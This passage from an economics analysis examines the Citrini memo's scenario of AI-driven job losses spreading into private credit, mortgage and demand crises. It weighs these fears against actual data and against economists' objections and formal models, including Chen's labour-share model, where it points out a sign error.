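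Higher yields hurt borrowers most when they have to replace an old loan. About $65 billion of software debt falls due in 2028 and 2029, and $45 billion of it is rated B- or lower, which means a high risk of default. A company that replaces $1 billion of debt at 13% instead of 9% pays an extra $40 million a year in interest. New loans are also harder to get. Vukelj (2026), in *Private Credit*, reported in October that direct lending to software companies owned by private equity was declining, with a few exceptions.

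Defaults have risen across private credit, though mostly for other reasons. The table shows the investment bank Houlihan Lokey's figures, which Noto reported in *Private Credit Defaults Signal Growing Borrower Stress* (2026).

| Borrowers | Quarter of 2026 | Share of borrowers in default | Share of loan principal in default |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | second | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| All | third | 3.7% | 1.5% |
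| Annual earnings under $100 million | third | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| Healthcare | third | 7.1% | 4.6% |
| Consumer companies | third | 4.6% | 2.5% |

Healthcare and consumer companies, not software companies, had the highest default rates. One of the bank's executives told Noto that the healthcare companies in trouble were generally not shrinking. They had borrowed heavily to buy other businesses and then struggled with higher interest costs. About 98% of the increase came from broken covenants rather than missed payments, and lenders often waive or rewrite a broken covenant without taking a loss.

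Withdrawals from a kind of fund that the memo leaves out caused more alarm. Many managers now sell individuals "semi-liquid" funds, whose investors can ask for their money back every quarter, up to a limit. In June Morgan Stanley capped withdrawals from a $7 billion fund at 5%, and Apollo again restricted them at one of its funds, Ehsan reported. An AI-assisted summary in The Culled Criterion's *Semi-Liquid Private Credit Hits the Redemption Wall* says that in the second quarter, for the first time, investors in 52 such funds took out more than they put in, and that managers held back another $10.7 billion of requests.

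The limits protect a fund from having to sell loans cheaply, but they also give investors a reason to ask for their money back before others do. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Semi-Liquid Private Credit Funds Are in Fragile Territory* (2026), which covers research by Itay Goldstein and Yao Zeng, describes the resulting conditions as run-like. Still, the pressure has eased in places. Requests at Blue Owl's flagship fund fell again in the third quarter, according to KSL's *Private credit roundup*, and Kelly (2026), in *After a tough year, are private credit funds and BDCs in line*, quoted an analyst in November who thought the dust was "beginning to settle". Randall (2026), in *Private credit defaults hit 5-year highs even as fundraising surges*, found in August that the industry was on course for a record year of fundraising even though defaults at four large lenders were at their worst since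 2021.

Official and expert assessments are mostly reassuring about whether losses would spread. According to Volkova's *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit* (2026), Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook said on 1 October that private credit did not seem to pose additional risks to the financial system for now, though she wanted more information about the opaque market. Moody's saw some of the strongest headwinds since the 2008 crisis but no existential threat, according to Goodwin's *Private Credit Tested as Volatility Rises* (2026). But in March Moody's downgraded a $13 billion fund that KKR co-manages, citing "asset quality challenges", according to the podcast Eurodollar University (2026).

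The economist Jason Furman gives the clearest reason for calm in *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders* (2026). He points out that the funds behind many private loans have about one dollar of debt for every dollar of their investors' money. If such a fund loses 10% of its assets, its investors lose 20% and its own lenders still get everything back. Before 2008, the firms that held the riskiest mortgage assets had borrowed 30 to 40 times their own money, so a loss of about 3% could wipe them out. Furman was writing about a crash in which AI investments fail, whereas in the memo AI succeeds and the companies that supply its customers fail. Low borrowing by the funds would limit the damage in both cases, but it would not protect an insurer that has to sell because of a new capital rule.

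### Good mortgages and lost salaries

The US mortgage market is worth about $13 trillion, a figure Chen credits to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. That is roughly five times the memo's figure for private credit. Lenders check a borrower's current income and assume it will continue, often for 30 years. In the 2008 crisis, many loans had been bad from the start. The memo's borrowers have excellent credit scores, steady jobs and 20% deposits, and their loans weaken only because AI reduces their income.

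In the memo, a product manager's pay falls from $180,000 a year to $45,000. A mortgage payment of $4,000 a month would take 27% of her old salary before tax and more than all of her new one. In the memo's 2027, households like hers pay the mortgage first, drawing on savings and retirement accounts and borrowing on credit cards, so mortgage statistics look healthy until the money runs out.

By June 2028, house prices have fallen over the year by 11% in San Francisco, 9% in Seattle and 8% in Austin, and more borrowers are missing payments in areas with many technology and finance workers. Missed payments are still well below their 2008 level, and the 38% fall in shares happens without a full mortgage crisis. Citrini expects shares to fall 57% from their peak only if the mortgage market breaks down later in 2028. That would take the S&P 500 to about 3,500.

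The deposits explain why the crisis could arrive so late, or not at all. Someone who bought a $1 million house with a $200,000 deposit owes at most $800,000. After an 11% fall the house is worth $890,000, so if she loses her job she can sell it and repay the bank. Banks would lose a lot only if prices fell much further, which is possible in the memo because the usual buyers of these houses are losing their salaries too.

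National figures show little sign of such trouble. Missed payments on consumer debts have risen, but only from unusually low levels after the pandemic to "about normal", according to Furman. Household debt has fallen from about 98% of GDP at its 2008 peak to 66%, and debt payments take 11% of income, down from 16%. But these figures cover all households, so they could hide problems among well-paid borrowers in a few cities, where the trouble begins in the memo.

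### Taxes, transfers and interest rates

In the memo, the government has less money just when more people need help. By early 2028, federal receipts are 12% below the official forecast, because income and payroll taxes depend on wages. Investors also start to doubt the bonds of states that rely on income tax.

A shift from wages to profits would probably explain less than half of that shortfall. Suppose the government collects 30% of wages and 21% of profits (the corporate tax rate). If 10% of GDP moved from wages to profits, as in the memo, receipts would fall by 0.9% of GDP, or about 5% of federal revenue, which is normally near 17% of GDP. The recession could account for much of the rest. Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget* notes that companies can also deduct the cost of AI investments, which reduces their taxable income in the short term.

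Without a recession, job losses from AI may even help the federal budget. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* describes a model in which AI reduces federal debt most when workers lose their jobs and the savings go to those at the top. Debt still rises relative to GDP in every case, partly because the government taxes only a fraction of income from capital.

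Congress is considering two bills as the memo ends. The Transition Economy Act would pay displaced workers directly, with money from borrowing and a tax on AI computing power. The more radical Shared AI Prosperity Act would give the public a claim on AI's profits and pay households a dividend. The parties quarrel about both while protesters block the entrances to Anthropic and OpenAI for three weeks. Both bills are invented, but Senator Bernie Sanders soon introduced a real one similar to the second, as Zaretsky reported in *AI Wealth, Family Credits, And Billionaire Taxes*. It would give the government half the equity of AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales and place it in a public fund.

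In Citrini's account, the Federal Reserve cannot solve the problem because expensive credit did not cause it. If an AI agent does the product manager's job for $200 a month, a company will not rehire her at her old salary just because interest rates fall. But lower rates would reduce mortgage payments and help software companies refinance their loans, so the Fed could do a good deal about the financial crash even if it could do little about the layoffs.

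Interest rates have so far moved in the opposite direction from the memo's scenario. In the memo, the yield on ten-year US government bonds falls from 4.3% to 3.2% in the four months after October 2026, as investors expect weaker spending. The actual yield was 5.08% on 2 December 2026, and traders expected the Fed to raise rates the following week, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). The yield would have to fall almost 1.9 percentage points in under three months to match the memo by February 2027.

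Share prices are closer to the memo's path. Kiplinger's *S&P 500 Joins Nasdaq in All-Time-High Territory* reported that the index reached a record on 6 October. AI shares then sold off in November and partly recovered. At 7,401.26 on 2 December, the S&P 500 was 7.5% below the memo's peak of 8,000 and 7% above its last close before the memo was published. Bond yields are a better test because a rising stock market fits many forecasts, while the memo's scenario depends on investors expecting weak demand. In late 2026 they were worried about inflation and oil. National Mortgage News' *Man Group says 5.5% yields risk cracking AI capex, US consumer* (2026) reported a September warning from the investment firm Man Group that yields of 5.5% could damage both AI investment and consumers. At such yields, homeowners and software companies could struggle with their debts even if AI had taken nobody's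 job, and rising prices would make it harder for the Fed to cut rates.

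## Economists' objections and attempts to model the scenario

Citrini never wrote down an economic model. Noah Smith complained on Noahpinion that this left readers guessing why the economy crashes. He could think of two vaguely plausible ways for an AI boom to end in a crash, but thought neither very likely. The economist Brad DeLong, whom Barro quoted, called the memo's reasoning "a conjuring trick, not an argument". But by April, researchers had published three formal models in which replacing workers with AI can reduce demand.

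### Does output have to equal spending?

Frank Flight made the accounting objection in a rebuttal that the trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) published on 24 February. In the national accounts, output always equals the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports. Flight argued that if AI raises measured output, at least one of these must rise too, so total demand cannot collapse at the same time. Pierre Yared, acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, agreed that the memo "violates some of the basic accounting in economics", according to PYMNTS's *White House Economist Rejects AI Doomsday Fears*.

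This objection applies only to the memo's 2026 boom, when output grows quickly and wages lag behind. Even then, investment in AI could make up the difference. By mid-2027, real output in the memo is falling along with spending, as in any recession. The accounting identity holds in a slump as well as in a boom, so it cannot rule out a slump.

Flight's better argument is that owners of capital would still spend some of the profits and companies could invest the rest, though he conceded that owners spend less of an extra dollar than workers do. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, argued similarly in Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026). He relied on Say's law, the principle that producing goods creates the income to buy them. AI companies can earn billions only if somebody buys what they make, so he expected prices to settle where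 most people could afford a great deal. In the memo, though, the first buyers are other companies, which pay for AI with money they used to spend on salaries.

Profits would have to fill a large gap in spending. Chen, whose model is described below, assumes that workers spend 85 cents of an extra dollar and owners 15 cents, although he cites estimates of 30 to 40 cents for owners. If 10% of national income moved from workers to owners, as in the memo, consumption would fall by 7% of national income, or by 5% if owners spent 35 cents. Flight put AI investment at $650 billion, about 2% of GDP. To fill the gap by itself, it would have to rise to 7 to 9% of GDP. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas raises the possibility that companies would not invest that much if they expected too few customers.

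Krugman thought the winners from AI would spend what the losers no longer could. The one exception he allowed was that losers who had borrowed heavily might cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs, but he saw no evidence of that. The losers in the memo do have large debts, but US households as a whole owe much less relative to GDP than they did in 2008.

### Cheaper services and new wants

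Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, objected that Citrini "freezes the economy at step one". In the scenario, workers lose income and spend less, but Citrini doesn't consider what happens to the price of the services they used to provide. If AI makes legal advice cheap, everyone who needs a lawyer has more to spend on other things. Flight added that people keep finding new things to want. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour working week by the early twenty-first century. He was right that productivity would rise sharply, but people mostly used the gains to consume more.

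Bloch (2026) gave an investor's version of this argument in a rival memo, *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE BOOM*, which keeps Citrini's date and many of its invented headlines but has a happier ending. In his scenario, AI agents cut the cost of tax preparation, insurance, financial advice and similar services by 40 to 70%, saving the median household $4,000 to $7,000 a year. Laid-off professionals use the same tools to start companies, and unemployment peaks at 5.8% in February 2027.

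| Event or measure | Citrini's memo | Bloch's memo |
|---|---|---|
| Job openings, October 2026 | below 5.5 million | below 5.5 million |
| Price of Zendesk's loan, September 2027 | 58 cents on the dollar | 58 cents on the dollar |
| Apollo's shares after new capital rules | down 22% | down 15%, then a recovery within the month |
| The laid-off product manager | drives for Uber for $45,000 a year | sells her own software and earns more than before |
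| San Francisco house prices, June 2028 | down 11% in a year | down 3% in a year |
| Unemployment, June 2028 | 10.2% | 3.1% |
| S&P 500, June 2028 | about 4,960 | above 12,000 |

Bloch is as selective as Citrini, but he focuses on the winners rather than the losers. He calculates that lower commissions would save home buyers $42 billion a year, but estate agents would lose that income. Demand would grow only if the buyers spent more of the money than the agents did, or if the agents found other work. The boom he describes therefore depends on new businesses hiring people quickly. Like Citrini, he was wrong about job openings. He also has service prices falling at an annual rate of 8 to 12% in early 2027, but consumer prices were still rising in late 2026.

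Cheaper services help least for the households worst hit in the memo's scenario, which still owe mortgages after losing much of their income. Chen points out that mortgage payments are fixed in dollars and that housing, health care and education may not get much cheaper. Bloch replies that a household can still pay its mortgage if its income drops 10% and its other expenses drop 20%. That is true, but the product manager in the memo loses 75% of her income.

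### The Engels' pause

Keynes's mistake is reassuring only if workers receive enough of the gains to pay for their new wants. In Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, output per person rose while wages stagnated. The economist Robert Allen named this period the Engels' pause after Friedrich Engels, who had described it. The technology analyst Paul Kedrosky raised it with Robert Armstrong, a Financial Times columnist who had tended to agree with the memo's critics. Armstrong then argued that a more nuanced view could support Citrini's scenario, Lichtenberg reported. Allen told him that the United States and Britain had been in another such pause since the early 1970s.

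The British case is good evidence that an economy can grow for decades without raising wages much. Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* likewise considers the distribution of income the memo's strongest subject. But the British case is poor evidence for a crash, because output kept rising and somebody must have bought it. If Allen is right about the 1970s, Americans have also lived with a pause for half a century without a displacement spiral. Citrini would answer that the labour share falls far faster in the memo.

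### How fast companies adopt AI

Flight doubted that companies could replace workers so quickly. In early 2026, job postings for software engineers were up 11% on a year earlier, and the share of Americans using AI daily for work was "unexpectedly stable". New technologies usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as the remaining users gain less from them.

Later figures also suggest gradual adoption. Gallup reported in November that 16% of US employees used AI at work every day in the third quarter of 2026, and 53% used it at least a few times a year. In December, Fortune reported Census Bureau figures showing that about a quarter of US businesses use AI, though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. However, these surveys count users, so they could understate the effect of a company replacing a department with AI agents that only a few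 employees supervise.

An S-curve can also be steep, so its shape alone does not determine how quickly companies will move through its middle. Chen uses one in his model, and at the speed he chose, adoption rises from 10% to 90% of its ceiling in about 2.2 years, assuming he measures time in years. That is as fast as anything in the memo.

Productivity figures give little sign that they have reached it. Output per hour grew roughly 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. But a broader measure of productivity, which removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder, grew only 0.07%, according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook thought AI's effect might take five to ten years to appear in such statistics, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter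 AI-Driven Job Loss*.

Even with slow adoption, the job losses would not be trivial. The economist Daron Acemoglu, a noted sceptic about AI's effect on productivity, told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that AI would probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade. If white-collar workers hold half of all jobs and bore all the losses, they would lose about 2% of their jobs a year, the pace that Shah thought the economy could "skate through".

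Flight also expected the price of computing power to limit layoffs. Replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more chips, data centres and electricity than AI uses now. That demand would make AI more expensive to run, and companies would keep workers wherever they were cheaper. One company in the memo replaces $30 million of wages with $15 million of AI, a saving that would disappear if AI prices doubled. But this limit may not last, because high prices also encourage suppliers to build more data centres. Chen assumes that the cost of using AI falls by 30% a year.

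### What central banks and governments could do

Flight expected democratic governments to tax, spend and regulate before losses on the memo's scale could build up. Cowen thought the Federal Reserve could still raise spending by its usual means. Fed officials disagreed about the danger. Governor Michael Barr described a possible "jobless boom" five days before the memo came out, according to Lichtenberg's *AI doomsday where many workers are 'essentially unemployable' is totally possible* (2026). Governor Christopher Waller thought Citrini had exaggerated AI's potential impact, according to Longport's *Federal Reserve Governor warns*. Cook said on 24 February that the Fed might be unable to reduce unemployment caused by AI without adding to inflation, according to Bloomberg's *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss* (2026).

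In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) built a model in which the central bank's response determines whether the economy slumps or booms. Workers spend everything they earn, while owners save part of their income because they value wealth for its own sake. When AI takes over more tasks, the owners' share of output rises from 40% to 43%.

Suppose output starts at 100, of which owners receive 40 and workers 60. Workers spend exactly what they earn, so the owners' income must equal what the owners consume and invest. If the owners' share of output rises to 43% and the central bank leaves the interest rate after inflation unchanged, owners still consume and invest 40. Output must therefore fall to 93, and workers receive 53. If the bank instead sets rates to keep everyone employed, output eventually rises by 10%.

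The slump therefore happens only if the central bank does not respond, which is unlikely when unemployment is rising. Fornaro and Wolf identify two harder problems. At first, companies need fewer workers, so full employment requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut nominal wages, so prices have to rise, which gives the Fed the dilemma that Cook described. Later, weak consumption may require interest rates below zero, which the Fed cannot set. They recommend employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour, because these reduce companies' costs while supporting workers' incomes.

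### Why companies would not hold back

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), which cites the memo, explains why companies would keep replacing workers even if executives could foresee that the layoffs would ruin their own customers. A company keeps the whole saving when it replaces a worker, but its rivals bear most of the lost sales.

Their illustrative numbers can be applied to a job that pays $100,000:

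- AI does the work for $30,000, so the company saves $70,000.
- The worker recovers 30% of her lost pay through a new job or benefits, which leaves her $70,000 short.
- She would have spent half of that on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35,000 in sales.
- With seven equal companies in the industry, her former employer loses only $5,000 of those sales.

The employer is $65,000 better off, while the industry gains only $35,000. Each further task costs more to automate than the last. With the costs Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume, every company automates 65% of its tasks, though each would earn more if all stopped at 35%. A company that holds back alone still loses sales because of its rivals' layoffs and gives up its own savings.

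A tax of $30,000 on each automated job would make the employer bear the full $35,000 loss. A tax on profits would not change the employer's decision, because the most profitable choice before the tax is still the most profitable after it. In this model, Shah's windfall tax could pay for help for displaced workers but would not slow the layoffs. The tax on computing power in the memo's fictional bill is closer to what Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend.

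Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give a better reason than Citrini does for companies to keep automating, but their model does not produce a crash. It covers one industry in one period, and prices fall until customers buy everything the companies make. The model also assumes at first that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products, but companies would still automate 61% of their tasks if owners spent half. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the clearest sign of the trap they describe would be profits falling during mass layoffs, and they accept that layoffs have not reached the necessary scale. US profits have so far risen much faster than wages.

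### Chen's race between lost and new tasks

Xupeng Chen, of New York University's department of electrical and computer engineering, modelled the whole spiral in March 2026. He called the result a stress test and not a forecast. His main equation describes how the labour share, *s*, changes over time:

*ds/dt* = −*d* · *f* − *β* · *π* + *ρ*

The first term is the direct loss of work to AI, where *d* is how far companies have adopted it and *f* is how strongly it replaces labour. The second term is the spiral, where *π* is the gap between companies' expected and actual sales, as a fraction of expected sales, and *β* is how strongly that gap drives them to automate. The last term, *ρ*, is the creation of new tasks for people.

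Three outcomes are possible. If new tasks appear faster than AI takes over old ones, the labour share holds steady or rises. If AI takes over tasks somewhat faster than new ones appear, the share falls and settles at a lower level. If AI improves faster than a threshold rate, disappointing sales cause so much further automation that the share falls towards zero unless the government intervenes.

Chen simulated AI capabilities growing by 5%, 20% and 40% a year. At 5%, the labour share declines slowly, much as it has in the past. Consumption falls by 5 to 12% over ten years at 20%, and by 15 to 30% at 40%, compared with a fall of 5% in the recession of 2007 to 2009. The crisis requires fast adoption, few new tasks, a strong response to weak sales, layoffs concentrated among high spenders, and a government that is slow to act. In the 20% case, transfers worth 10% of output that begin within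 six months keep the labour share above 40%.

Chen also ran the model 2,000 times with different combinations of settings. In the median run, new tasks absorbed the displaced workers, but in about 14% of runs demand fell short by more than 30%. The 14% is the share of bad outcomes among the settings Chen chose to sample, so it is not a probability, even though it resembles van Geelen's odds of 10 to 15%. Chen also deliberately made some assumptions pessimistic, including how little owners spend.

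Chen's proof that the three outcomes exist contains a sign error. In the main equation, a fall in the labour share reduces consumption, so sales disappoint, companies automate more and the share falls further. This feedback should push the economy away from balance, but the proof treats it as pulling the economy back. The printed stability condition is also easier to meet when AI replaces labour more strongly, although Chen says the opposite when he explains it.

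His formula for the threshold also does not follow from that condition. With his own settings, it puts the threshold at about 44% growth a year even if no new tasks appear, which is higher than the 40% growth in the run he presents as explosive. These mistakes do not refute the idea of a race between lost and new tasks, but Chen has not shown how fast AI must improve before the spiral takes over.

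His tests against real data do not depend on the proof. He writes that one sign the scenario is wrong would be wages in AI-exposed occupations growing at least as fast as the average by 2028. Between 2019 and 2023 they grew more slowly, but they had also done so before 2019, and the further slowdown was not statistically significant. More recent figures support the critics. *GAGI* (2026) cites a finding that weekly wages in industries highly exposed to AI have risen 16.7% since autumn 2022, against 7.5% across the economy. Part of that rise could come from companies hiring fewer junior workers, which raises average pay even if nobody gets a raise.
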